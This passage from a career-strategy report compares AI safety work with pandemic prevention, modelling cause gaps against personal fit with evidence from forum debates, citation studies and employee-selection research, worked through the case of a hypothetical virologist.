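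### If some AI safety work does harm

The discussion so far has assumed that every worker reduces the risk they work on by at least a little. In the comments on Hazem's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, wrote that the hard part of AI safety is having a positive effect at all. He thinks that worthless research does harm by distracting people, and that researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false hope.

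Michael Dickens, another commenter on the post, believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. He also suspects that work on making current models behave well draws people away from problems that will matter more for superintelligence. He wouldn't advise anyone to start a career in AI safety until they can explain why earlier work did harm and how they would avoid doing the same harm.

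Hazem proposed a simple way to include this. Suppose there is a 90% chance that doubling the field removes 10% of the risk and a 10% chance that it adds 10%. On average, doubling then removes 8% (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10), so *G* is 80% of what it would be if the work were certain to help. Another commenter pointed to a model from the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which a small alignment project usually has no effect, but has a 70% chance of doing good if it has any. If the good and bad effects are the same size, AI safety work is worth only 40% as much as it would be without the harm:

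| Chance that AI safety work helps | Chance that it does equal harm | *G*, if it would otherwise be 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

If the harm is twice as large as the benefit, a 70% chance of helping leaves a tenth of the value (0.7 − 2 × 0.3), and *G* falls to 0.25. If the chance of helping is lower, *G* can become negative, in which case even a person with no special talent for pandemic prevention should prefer it.

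This discount should apply only if the original estimate left out harmful work. Someone who estimates that doubling AI safety research would remove 5% of the risk may already have subtracted the harm some of that research would do.

Biosecurity work can also do harm, for example if researchers publish details that help someone build a weapon. Abbey recommends defensive measures such as protective equipment partly because they are harder to misuse. Denkenberger and colleagues see no obvious reason why either AI safety or resilient foods should be more likely to backfire, and equal chances would leave the ratio between them unchanged. But if AI safety has a 70% chance of helping and pandemic work has a 95% chance, *G* falls to 44% of its original value ((0.7 − 0.3) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05)).

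### If only people alive now count

For someone who counts only people alive today, a disaster matters in proportion to how many of them it kills or hurts, so pandemics that wouldn't threaten human survival become much more important.

Suppose again that AI has a 25% chance of killing all 8 billion people and a pandemic has a 2% chance. The expected deaths are 2 billion from AI and 160 million from pandemics. A 10% chance of a lesser pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity adds another 80 million. Expected deaths from AI are then 8.3 times those from pandemics instead of 12.5 times, and *G* based on the specialist headcounts drops from 1.8 to 1.2, provided that workers can reduce the risk of both kinds of pandemic equally well.

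*G* would drop further if some of the AI catastrophes left people alive. If AI systems held all the power and humanity never regained control, that might be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. If half of the 25% were like that, and people alive today were no worse off, *G* would be about 0.6.

Timing could have the opposite effect. People alive today will escape a catastrophe that happens after they die, so a risk spread over the next century matters less to them than one concentrated in the next decade. If most of the risk from AI comes early and the risk from pandemics is spread out, *G* rises.

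Denkenberger and colleagues also compared AI safety with resilient foods by the cost of saving present lives. They estimated that AI safety would cost between $16 and $12,000 per expected life saved, while preparing resilient foods for smaller disasters that cut world food production by about a tenth would cost between $0.20 and $400. Resilient foods are cheaper by a factor of 80 at the low end and 30 at the high end. AI safety still compares well with most charity on this view. Todd points out that cutting the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point is equivalent to saving about 80 million people.

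### A range for the gap

The values below all assume a 25% risk from AI and, except where stated, a 2% risk from pandemics. The row with a *G* of 1.8 uses the specialist headcounts and equal solvability, and each of the other rows differs from it in one assumption.

| Assumption | *G* |
|---|---|
| The risk from pandemics is 0.2% | 18 |
| Both fields already have equal effort, as a wide count of biosecurity spending might suggest | 12.5 |
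| Shaping AI's benefits doubles the value of AI safety work | 3.6 |
| Specialist headcounts and equal solvability | 1.8 |
| Only people alive now count, and lesser pandemics add 80 million expected deaths | 1.2 |
| Pandemic prevention is twice as solvable | 0.9 |
| AI safety work has a 30% chance of doing as much harm as it would have done good | 0.7 |

A *G* of about 1 to 4 is reasonable for someone who accepts the midpoints of Cotra's estimates and the specialist headcounts. The low end requires pandemic prevention to be nearly twice as solvable as AI safety, and the high end requires AI safety work to do a lot of good besides preventing catastrophe. The virologist's *G* of 5 would be right if the two problems were equally solvable and AI safety had only two and a half times as much effort as pandemic prevention.

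Larger gaps are possible, but only if we doubt that biology could end humanity or count existing health spending towards work that specialists say hardly anyone is doing. *G* usually falls far below 1 only when two assumptions both favour pandemic work. For example, *G* is about 0.4 if pandemic prevention is twice as solvable as AI safety and AI safety work has a 30% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good.

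Hazem would act on a comparison between careers only if one seemed at least about five times better than the other, and most of these values for *G* differ from 1 by less than a factor of five.

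## How much people differ and how well they can predict it

If *G* is between 1 and 4, an *R* of 4 justifies staying in biosecurity, but an *R* of 1.2 often doesn't. Two people in the same job can easily differ fourfold in what they achieve. However, the virologist needs to know how much her own output would differ between two jobs, and she has done only one of them.

### Start-ups, bestsellers and citations

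The most striking figures on performance come from extreme fields. Daniel and Todd (2021) report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that, among companies funded by the investor Y Combinator, the top 0.5% account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. The top 1% of successful authors spend over 25 times as many weeks on the New York Times bestseller list as the median successful author.

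Daniel and Todd reviewed research on science, business, the arts and ordinary employment. They called the review shallow and warned that they hadn't checked every spreadsheet carefully. They mainly distinguish between differences seen afterwards and differences someone could have predicted. Lottery winners end up vastly richer than losers, but nobody can pick them out beforehand, so a large prize is no reason to think one ticket-holder has better prospects than another.

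The differences people see afterwards vary enormously between fields. If everyone produced the same amount, the top 1% would account for 1% of the total. Daniel and Todd give these shares instead:

| Measure | Share of the total from the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Founders' equity in Y Combinator companies | Over 80% |
| Weeks on the fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six | 46% |
| Career citations, among physicists with long careers | 7% |
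| Career papers, among the same physicists | 4% |
| Output in moderately complex jobs, such as cook | 3.7% |
| Output in simple jobs, such as mail carrier | 3% |

By this measure, the number of papers a physicist writes looks more like a cook's output than a novelist's sales.

A commenter on Daniel and Todd's forum post doubted that the top authors were 25 times as talented, and thought it more likely that they and their marketing teams were slightly better in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Citations work similarly, because researchers tend to cite the same paper even if the next best is nearly as good. The commenter pointed out that almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, but a local landscaping company can do well without the world's best landscaper.

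The virologist's job has elements of both. If she invents a way to detect viruses that hundreds of cities can copy, a small improvement in it could do a lot of good. Running one city's daily samples is more like landscaping.

Daniel and Todd agreed with much of this, but Todd replied that large differences can have other causes, such as luck or abilities that multiply, so that someone who is both clever and hard-working achieves much more than someone with only one of those qualities. But if two abilities each vary about as much as IQ scores do, multiplying them produces little inequality, with the top 1% of people accounting for only about 1.6% of the total. Inequality as large as that in the top half of the table takes many such factors, or a few that vary much more.

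### Predictable differences in science

The best evidence that people can predict large differences comes from science. Daniel and Todd relied mainly on a 2016 paper by Sinatra and colleagues, who studied 2,887 physicists and modelled each paper's citations as the physicist's ability multiplied by luck. Luck explained most of the variation between single papers, but much of the luck averaged out over a long career.

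In this model, a physicist at the 99th percentile for ability gets 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median physicist. The gap is larger for total career citations, where the 99th percentile is 7.5 times the median, because the total also depends on luck and on how many papers someone writes.

Sinatra and colleagues predicted scientists' later success from their early papers much better than chance, but with large errors. Among scientists who went on to write more than 70 papers, about 40% of forecasts based on the first 20 fell outside a margin of error that should cover about 95% of cases. Forecasting also takes a long time, because the method counts citations ten years after publication. Estimating someone's ability from six years of papers therefore means waiting sixteen years. The virologist is fifteen years past her doctorate, so her record in virology is almost long enough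 for such an estimate, but she has no record in AI safety.

In mathematics, too, each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad is associated with 4.5% more citations later. The maximum score is 42, so if that pattern held across the whole range, someone with full marks could expect about six times as many citations as someone with none. That is a large, predictable difference between people, but we can't tell from this how well the same contestants would have done in biology.

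80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, Todd's summary of the review, suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th in a field like science could multiply someone's expected output several times. The citation figures imply a smaller gain, since a physicist at the 90th percentile has about 1.5 times the career citations of one at the 80th, and one at the 95th has about twice as many. The gain is closer to threefold for time on the bestseller list. These are differences in actual results, and the differences someone could have predicted must be smaller.

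After the review, Daniel and Todd were a little less confident that highly unequal, predictable performance is widespread. Their best guess was still that it is common in complex work whose results can grow almost without limit, such as research or leading an organisation. They admitted this guess relied more on their general impressions than on the studies they had reviewed.

### Ordinary jobs

Many jobs in AI safety and biosecurity involve managing projects, writing reports or organising events. For these jobs, the personnel research is probably a better guide than start-up valuations. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, used the standard deviation to measure how much workers' output varied around the average. If output follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of workers are within one standard deviation of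 the average.

They found a standard deviation of about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in the most complex ones, such as medicine. Output varied considerably more in sales jobs. In the most complex jobs, a worker one standard deviation above average produces about 2.8 times as much as a worker one standard deviation below it (1.48 ÷ 0.52). In simple jobs, the ratio is about 1.5.

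These percentages describe everyone who applies for a job. Output varies less among the people employers hire, as Schmidt and Hunter (1998) noted. Personal fit compares someone with the other people likely to take the job, so the narrower spread is often the relevant one. Someone who is much better than the average applicant to an AI safety organisation may not be much better than its average employee.

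These studies can't show how good the very best people are. Hunter and colleagues rejected the bell curve for complex jobs because, with a standard deviation of 48%, it would give about 2% of workers a negative output. Daniel and Todd considered this a weak argument, since the true distribution might stop at zero.

Some management researchers argue that individual performance usually follows a power law, where each doubling of output divides the number of people who reach that level by the same factor. A few people can then produce much of the total. One of their analyses, from 2016, covered 229 datasets and about 625,000 people. Critics had already argued in 2014 that large departures from the bell curve often result from how researchers measure performance.

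Daniel and Todd had doubts about the statistics on both sides. The critics mostly tested an alternative with a thinner tail than a power law, partly because their software had trouble with power laws. The 2016 analysis left out other unequal distributions, and it fitted power laws to entire datasets, although a power law often describes only the people above some threshold. In 2009, three researchers re-examined 24 published examples of power laws and ruled out a power law in seven. In all but one of the others, another distribution fitted about as well.

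The choice of method can greatly change the estimated share of the top performers. When the same bestseller data were analysed with two software packages, the top 1% of authors accounted for 71% of the total in one analysis and 46% in the other, so someone whose career plan depends on joining the top 1% can't know how much that would be worth.

### How well employers predict performance

Employers have tried for over a century to predict who will do a job well. 80,000 Hours used to report that the best predictors had a correlation of about 0.5–0.65 with job performance, citing a 2016 paper by Schmidt and colleagues. A correlation of 0 means a predictor is no help, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

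Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that most of these estimates were too high. The older figures below come from Schmidt and Hunter (1998). Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list them alongside the new ones in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

| Predictor | Older correlation | Revised correlation |
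|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The disagreement is about a correction researchers make because they usually know how well people perform only if an employer hired them. If the employer hired the half of applicants with the best test scores, the scores of those hired vary only 60% as much as the scores of all applicants, which makes the test look less useful than it was. To correct for this, researchers raise the correlation between test scores and performance by about two-thirds.

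But in about 80% of the studies, researchers gave the test to existing employees, whom the employer had chosen in some other way. Earlier reviews had applied the large correction to these studies too. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the right correction for them is generally under 10%.

Oh and colleagues questioned several of these choices in 2023. Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they supported corrections where researchers had the necessary information, but that many studies don't record how employees got their jobs. Cucina and Hayes argued in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* that the lower figure for mental ability leads to several paradoxes. Sackett and colleagues list a newer estimate for mental ability of only 0.23.

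Employers can predict job performance better by combining tests. Across combinations of up to five common predictors, Sackett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.47, not far below the 0.51 that the older figures implied. But the results vary between workplaces. Structured interviews have an average correlation of 0.42, but Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation is below 0.18 in about a tenth of settings.

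### What a correlation does to a forecast

A correlation of 0.5 means that the best forecast of performance is half as many standard deviations from average as the test score. Suppose someone scores one standard deviation above average on a test for a complex job, better than about 84% of candidates. Their forecast performance is half a standard deviation above average, better than about 69% of candidates. With Hunter and colleagues' spread of 48%, their expected output is 24% above average, but they still have a 28% chance of performing below average.

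The same calculation for other correlations, assuming bell curves throughout, gives:

| Correlation | Expected output after a score one standard deviation above average | Chance that someone who scores above average also performs above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.31 times average | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1.24 times average | 67% |
| 0.4 | 1.19 times average | 63% |
| 0.07 | 1.03 times average | 52% |

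Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. So even if Schmidt and colleagues were right and Sackett and colleagues wrong, a good test would often be mistaken about a particular person.

80,000 Hours notes that these studies predict performance only over the next couple of years, so forecasts for a whole career are probably worse. It also cites a 2014 review in which the amount of deliberate practice explained about 20% of the differences in performance in fields such as sport, chess and music, but only 1% in other professions.

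The studies may understate how well people can predict fit, because they cover people who applied for the job, most of whom already suited it reasonably well. It is easier to predict that a person who hates programming would make a poor software engineer than to say which of two keen programmers would be better.

### Why a hundredfold spread doesn't give a hundredfold fit ratio

In the study of expert performance that 80,000 Hours cites, the most productive contributor in a field was usually about 100 times as prolific as the least productive. The study compares different people in one field, not one person in two fields as *R* does, so it doesn't show that choosing the right field could multiply someone's impact by 100.

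Suppose the best person in biosecurity does 100 times as much good as the worst because her general abilities make her 10 times as productive, her specialist knowledge doubles that, and luck multiplies it by another five. Her general abilities would help her equally in AI safety, so they cancel when she divides one fit by the other. She can't know in advance which field would bring her better luck, so luck doesn't affect the forecast either. Only the specialist factor of 2 remains, so she can expect an *R* of about 2 if the other people in the two fields are about equally able.

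Some abilities clearly carry over to new work better than others, though they don't divide neatly into general and specialist. *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success*, an older 80,000 Hours article, explains that general mental ability helps mainly because people who have more of it learn what they need for a job faster. This would help anyone retraining for AI safety. Diligence should carry over too, as should judgement about which projects are worth doing.

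Specialist knowledge carries over less well. Sackett and colleagues' results suggest that what someone knows matters much more than how long they have worked, since tests of job knowledge correlate 0.40 with performance and years of experience only 0.07. The virologist's fifteen years are therefore weak evidence that she is a strong fit for biosecurity, unless she learned things her competitors don't know. Contacts and reputation, such as her standing with health officials, probably carry over even less well.

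The correlation between mental ability and job performance is disputed. If it were 0.65, mental ability would explain about 42% of the differences in performance between people in a job, but at 0.31 it would explain only about 10%. At the lower figure, specialist abilities that could raise *R* might explain more of the differences, but so might luck, and the correlation doesn't show how much of the remainder is due to each.

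Some values of *R* are very large simply because a person lacks the basic skills for a job. A virologist who never learned to program would achieve almost nothing as a machine learning engineer, so her *R* for that job could easily be 100. But she wouldn't choose that job, so her decision should depend on her *R* for the best AI safety job open to her.

### A graduate and the virologist

A 22-year-old biology graduate who has taken one virology course and taught herself some programming might have general abilities that would make her 1.25 times as productive as average in either field. Over time, she would learn the specialist knowledge for whichever one she chose. If she enjoys laboratory work and so would do 10% better in biosecurity, her *R* is 1.1. Any *G* above 1.1 favours AI safety, however good she would be at both.

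The virologist might have the same general abilities. Her knowledge and contacts multiply her productivity by 1.6 in biosecurity, giving her a fit of 2 (1.25 × 1.6). Lacking them in AI safety multiplies it by 0.4, giving her a fit of 0.5 (1.25 × 0.4). Her *R* is 4. If her general abilities were twice as good, her fits would be 4 and 1, and her *R* would still be 4.

She knows least about the factor of 0.4, because it has to allow for everything she would learn after moving. If the true value is 0.8, her *R* is only 2.

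The graduate has much less evidence about herself, but her mistakes are probably smaller and less harmful. If she guesses that her *R* is 1.1 and it is really 0.9, the difference will rarely affect her choice. She would also lose less by leaving a field after a year than the virologist would by giving up her group.

Early results in a new field might be misleading. 80,000 Hours advises people to look at how fast they are improving compared with others who have similar experience, rather than at how good they are now. Research on young people supports this to some extent. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) note that this research generally finds that better early performance predicts better later performance, but it mostly covers young people who haven't reached the highest level.

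Beautiful Minds' *Rethinking the Origins of Greatness* reports that rapid early progress was common among exceptional young performers but uncommon among adults who became world-class, who were more likely to have practised several disciplines. Young stars were still more likely than other young people to reach the top, so early success has some predictive value. But a slow start shouldn't rule anyone out, and a background in another field may be less of a handicap than it feels.

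### Misjudging one's own fit

Joris and others have argued that people often overestimate their fit for the field they already like. One way people do this is by mistaking interest for ability. In Sackett and colleagues' figures, the match between someone's interests and their job has a correlation of only 0.24 with performance. The match is also a poor guide to enjoyment. Todd's career book cites a correlation of about 0.19 between interest match and job satisfaction.

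An unfair comparison can also bias the virologist towards biosecurity. If she gets stuck on the second page of a machine learning paper and concludes that virology suits her better, she is comparing her ability as a beginner with her ability as an expert. 80,000 Hours' *How to identify your personal strengths* warns against focusing on absolute performance and suggests looking for things that went unusually well compared with people of similar experience. She should compare her first month of machine learning with another biologist's first month, or with her own first month in a virology laboratory.

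Self-doubt can distort the comparison for people already in AI safety. A new researcher who is slower than most of the other participants on a competitive training programme might decide that he has no talent for the field and start looking at jobs in biosecurity. But the programme admitted only strong applicants, so he could still be above average among people working in AI safety.

A single bad result is also weak evidence. If a test has a correlation of 0.4 with performance, about 37% of the people who would perform above average get a below-average score. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Oprah Winfrey, whom a television station fired as a news anchor and called "unfit for TV". Her story is memorable because she succeeded, so we can't infer from it how often such judgements are wrong. A rejection from an employer may be even weaker evidence than a test score, because it also depends on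 how many places there were.

People can correct both mistakes by moving each estimate towards the average, and further when the evidence is weaker. The virologist has a long record in biosecurity, so she might move that estimate a fifth of the way from 2 towards 1, to 1.8. Her estimate of 0.5 for AI safety is based on little more than a few difficult papers, so she might move it halfway towards 1, to 0.75. Her *R* then falls from 4 to 2.4.

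This gives her the reason she lacked earlier for adjusting one estimate more than the other. But the result depends on which average she uses. A fit of 1 is the average for people already in AI safety, and most of them didn't switch from another science in their forties. If established biologists who switch have an average fit of 0.5, she should leave her AI safety estimate unchanged, and her *R* is 3.6. She could ask people who have made the same move how it went, though those who failed may be hard to find.

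### Cheap tests and what they can reveal

80,000 Hours advises people to test their fit in stages, starting with whatever costs least. For the virologist, the stages might look like this:

| Test | Time | What she could learn | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read about AI safety jobs and what people in them do all day | 2–5 hours | Whether she has overlooked a suitable role | Whether she would be good at it |
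| Talk to someone who does the job | 2 hours | What the work is like from hour to hour | Whether that person's experience is typical |
| Talk to three more people and read a book or two | 20 hours | Which abilities drive success, and whether people agree about them | How she would perform under real conditions |
| Do a short project or apply for jobs | 1–4 weeks | Whether she finishes the work, how fast she improves and what employers think of her | How good she would be after years of practice |
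| Take a placement or a trial job | 2–24 months | How she performs beside colleagues | Whether her progress would continue |

The early stages are mostly useful for ruling things out. According to 80,000 Hours, people routinely dismiss whole areas, such as government, without being able to explain what anyone there does. Talking to a policy researcher for two hours could correct that mistake, but the virologist couldn't learn from it whether she would be good at policy research.

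She could also ask experienced people to predict how well she would do. 80,000 Hours suggests averaging at least five such predictions, preferably from people who have hired for the role. Expert assessors can be quite good at spotting poor prospects. Daniel and Todd describe a Canadian programme that rates inventions. Of the inventions it rated highest, 55% succeeded commercially, while none it rated lowest did, even though many inventors ignored a bad rating and went ahead.

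Short projects resemble the work samples that employers use, but they work less well for people changing fields. Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and tests of job knowledge generally don't suit jobs that people learn after they start. If the virologist spends two weeks studying how an AI model represents information, she will mostly learn that she is a beginner. She would learn more by testing whether a model gives dangerous advice about viruses, or by managing a small project for an AI safety group, because those are jobs she might take.

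Good tests of personal fit also vary between careers. The forum post *How to make career decisions and have impact* notes that someone exploring biology would need very different tests from the ones its author used for journalism. A person can draft a policy memo in a weekend and ask an expert to criticise it, but may need months to find out whether they are good at laboratory research.

Even an unreliable test can be worth the time. In the earlier example, the virologist's fit for AI safety is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, *G* is 5, and she would do 2 units of good by staying. She would expect to do 2.5 units if she left without testing her fit, and 3.25 if she could first learn it for certain. If she instead took a test that is right two-thirds of the time, which is about as good as a correlation of 0.5, she should expect 3.17 units from leaving after a good result. After a bad result,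 she should expect only 1.83, so she would stay and do 2. Her average would be 2.58 units, 0.08 more than without the test.

If her career lasts twenty years, 0.08 units is about as much good as she does in ten months in biosecurity. A two-week project is therefore well worth doing, but a two-year placement that was no more accurate would not be worth it if she did nothing useful during it. If the test were right only 63% of the time, as with a correlation of 0.4, the gain would be worth about six weeks of her work. If it were right less than 62.5% of the time, the test would be worth nothing, because she should leave regardless of the result.

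Several tests are much better than one if they make different mistakes. If three independent tests are each right two-thirds of the time, the majority result is right 74% of the time, which raises the gain to 0.23 units, or more than two years of her work. Asking three friends from the same laboratory wouldn't have this effect, because they would probably all make the same mistakes. A project, a job application and a frank conversation with someone who hires for the role would be a better combination.

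## How large a gap personal fit can outweigh

The virologist's *R* is 4, or 2.4 once she allows for how little she knows about her prospects in AI safety. Either number is larger than some plausible values of *G* and smaller than others. But she is one made-up person, and the claim that fit can outweigh the difference between causes is about people in general. To test it, we need to know how many people have an *R* larger than *G*.

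Nobody has measured how large a gap personal fit can outweigh, so the model below is this report's own illustration. The idea behind it dates from 1951, when the economist Roy asked who would choose to hunt and who would choose to fish. Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, gives a version in which each worker has two skills, can sell only one of them, and picks the job that pays more. Workers compare the ratio of their own skills with the ratio of average pay in the two jobs. Replacing pay with good done gives the rule that compares *R* with *G*. Under this rule, even the best AI safety researcher in the world should work on pandemics if her *R* is larger than *G*.

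### How many people have a large enough fit ratio

Suppose a large group of people could enter either field and have no special experience in either. Suppose also that their fit for each field is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of fit follows a bell curve. A log scale is convenient because it puts someone twice as productive as the median and someone half as productive equally far from it.

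The spread, σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of the logarithm of fit within one cause. If σ is 1, about two-thirds of people are between 0.37 and 2.7 times as productive as the median, and someone at the 99th percentile is about ten times as productive. This spread is slightly wider than that of career citations among physicists, where the 99th percentile was 7.5 times the median.

The correlation, ρ (rho), measures how closely people's fit for one cause follows their fit for the other. If ρ is 1, everyone has an *R* of 1. If ρ is 0, someone's fit for biosecurity doesn't help predict their fit for AI safety.

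Together these give τ (tau), the spread of the logarithm of *R*:

τ = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

Abilities that help equally in both fields cancel out, so τ shrinks as ρ rises. The share of people whose *R* is larger than *G* is

1 − Φ(ln *G* ÷ τ)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ (phi) is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations from its average. With σ at 1 and ρ at 0.5, τ is also 1. Since ln 3 is about 1.1, only people at least 1.1 standard deviations above average should choose the other cause when *G* is 3. That is about 14% of the group.

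| Assumptions | τ | *G* = 2 | *G* = 3 | *G* = 5 | *G* = 10 | *G* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 | 1 | 24% | 14% | 5% | 1% | 2 in a million |
| σ = 1, ρ = 0 | 1.4 | 31% | 22% | 13% | 5% | 0.06% |
| σ = 1, ρ = 0.5, but forecasts of *R* have a correlation of only 0.5 with the truth | 0.5 (forecasts) | 8% | 1.4% | 0.06% | 2 in a million | Almost nobody |
| σ = 0.4, ρ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.3% | 0.003% | Almost nobody | Almost nobody |

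If *G* is 1, half the group should choose the other cause under any of these assumptions. The share falls quickly as *G* rises. Brewer suggested that differences in performance could easily outweigh a one- to tenfold difference between causes. In the first row, they do so for about one person in four when *G* is 2, but for only one in 100 when *G* is 10.

People who pass would lose a lot by ignoring their fit. In the first row at a *G* of 3, they would do about 1.7 times as much good on average in the other cause as in AI safety. Across the whole group, if returns don't diminish, letting everyone follow the rule does only about 4% more good than sending them all into AI safety, because most of them would do more good there anyway. At a *G* of 10, the gain is about 0.1%.

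The table shows that fit hardly ever matters at a gap of 100, which supports a point Carl Shulman made in reply to Michael Dickens. In *If Causes Differ Astronomically in Cost-Effectiveness* (2020), Dickens doubted claims that some causes are 10³⁰ times better than others, and concluded that people should pay attention to fit. Shulman replied that this overlooked differences of 100 or 1,000 times, which would be enough to settle most choices.

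The smallest shares depend on the exact shape of the bell curve, so we shouldn't take them literally. If *R* instead followed a power law with the same overall spread, very large fit ratios would be more common, and the first row would be about 11% at a *G* of 3, 2% at 10 and 0.07% at 100. That last share is about one person in 1,300, which is still very few, though far more than the two in a million under the bell curve. In *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, Honore and Heckman (1990) found that most major implications of the log-normal version hold for a wider family of skill distributions, but they were studying earnings, not how many people have extreme ratios.

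### What people can know about their own ratio

The first two rows assume that people know their *R*. If their forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, the forecasts vary only half as much as the real ratios, and 1.4% of people have reason to choose the other cause when *G* is 3. About nine in ten of the people who would do more good in the other cause can't tell, so they sensibly choose AI safety.

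A correlation of 0.5 may be too high. The employment research measured how well tests predict performance in one job, but *R* compares performance in two. Suppose the virologist takes one test for each field, each test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance, and their errors are unrelated. When she subtracts one result from the other, the ability that the two fields share cancels out, but both sets of errors remain. With ρ at 0.5, the difference between the test results has a correlation of 0.38 with the real difference in her fit. At that accuracy, about 0.2% of people have strong enough evidence of personal fit to outweigh a *G* of 3.

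A σ of 1 may also be too high. With a σ of 0.4, the standard deviation of output is about 42% of the average, between the figures Hunter and colleagues found for moderately complex jobs and for the most complex jobs. Even in physics, much of the spread in citations comes from luck. Sinatra and colleagues' measure of a physicist's lasting ability is only 2.9 times as high at the 99th percentile as at the median, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.46.

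If σ is 0.4, ρ is 0.5 and forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, only about 2% of people have a forecast advantage in fit large enough to outweigh a *G* of 1.5. For a new graduate choosing between ordinary jobs, fit is then little more than a tiebreaker between causes.

Personal fit can still matter a great deal in choosing a job within a cause. Buck, another commenter on Dickens's post, thought that differences between causes normally far outweigh personal fit, but that jobs within one cause are much closer in value, so fit usually decides between them. The variety of jobs also makes a person's best options in two causes more alike in fit. Suppose each cause has five kinds of job that need unrelated abilities, and everyone takes the one they would be best at. The spread of people's fit for a cause is then only about two-thirds of the spread for a single job, because someone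 who is bad at research may be good at operations. With σ at 1 and ρ at 0, the share of people for whom fit outweighs a *G* of 3 drops from 22% to about 12%.

### What experience adds

The virologist doesn't belong in that group, because she has spent fifteen years becoming better at one of the two jobs. We can add this to the model as a head start, which is the typical *R* of people with her background. If her experience triples her output in biosecurity and being a beginner cuts it to three-tenths of the average in AI safety, her head start is 3 ÷ 0.3, or 10. The share of people like her who should stay is

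1 − Φ((ln *G* − ln head start) ÷ τ)

When *G* equals the head start, the two logarithms cancel and exactly half should stay. With τ at 1:

| *G* | No head start | Head start of 4 | Head start of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 76% | 95% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 76% |
| 10 | 1% | 18% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.03% | 2% | 14% |
| 100 | 2 in a million | 0.06% | 1% |

So a tenfold gap outweighs personal fit for almost everyone in the first group, but for a specialist with a tenfold head start, the two options are about equal. The virologist's figures imply a head start of 4 (1.6 ÷ 0.4). If *G* is 5, 41% of people like her should stay. Unless she has evidence that she is one of them, her best estimate of *R* is still 4, which is less than *G*, so she should leave.

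*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tended to have. This held across fields, career stages and levels of productivity. The finding is a reason to think specialists have a head start greater than 1, though it doesn't show that anyone has a head start of 10.

Even new graduates may have a small head start in their own field. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programmes are at a disadvantage if they try to change discipline, even before they have built up much expertise or reputation. Those who changed discipline and got in were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to have exceptional careers. The disadvantage in admissions seemed to be about three-quarters smaller if one of the applicant's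 referees published in the new field, so some of it may reflect admissions committees' doubts about outsiders rather than how well they would do.

Changing direction may do less harm in a field that is itself changing. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) looks at machine learning researchers during the rise of deep learning, when older methods rapidly lost ground. Most researchers' work overlapped moderately (25–50%) with what they had done before, but that group produced less per person than the field's average. The relationship between changing direction and success also depended more on circumstances than earlier studies had suggested. If AI safety is changing just as quickly, the people already in it also have to keep relearning their jobs, and the virologist's handicap may be smaller than she fears. But the study followed people already in machine learning, and she would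 be coming from a much more distant field.

### When the gap itself is uncertain

In practice, the virologist would have a range for *G*. Since she wants to do the most expected good, she should estimate the expected good done by an average worker in each cause and compare her *R* with the ratio of the two, which isn't necessarily the middle of the range.

Averaging the possible ratios gives a different answer. The forum post *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* explains the problem in general terms. If a quantity is equally likely to be 1 or 2, dividing 1 by its average gives 0.67, but the average of 1 ÷ 1 and 1 ÷ 2 is 0.75. For causes, the difference can be much larger. Suppose the virologist gives equal weight to the two experts in the earlier example, who each put a different cause ten times ahead. With AI safety on top of the ratio, the average of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, which seems to favour AI safety,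 but putting pandemic prevention on top would give 5.05 in its favour instead.

The real value of *G* depends on what the experts disagree about. If they agree that a pandemic worker does 1 unit of good and disagree only about AI safety, an AI safety worker does 5.05 units on average, so *G* is 5.05. If they disagree only about pandemic prevention, *G* is 0.2. If they disagree about both causes, as they did in the earlier example, the averages are equal and *G* is 1.

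The same distinction matters in an example that William Kiely gave in reply to Dickens. Someone is 55% confident that cause A is a million times as cost-effective as cause B, and 45% confident of the reverse. Kiely wrote that this person should expect A to be 100,000 times as cost-effective. But if the weaker cause does 1 unit of good in either case, A does about 550,000 units on average and B about 450,000. The difference between these averages is 100,000, but their ratio is only about 1.2. Kiely argued that such a person might still choose B to cooperate with others, but even a slightly better fit with B would be enough reason to choose it.

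For a continuous range, we can use a property of the log-normal distribution:

expected value = median × e^(*s*² ÷ 2)

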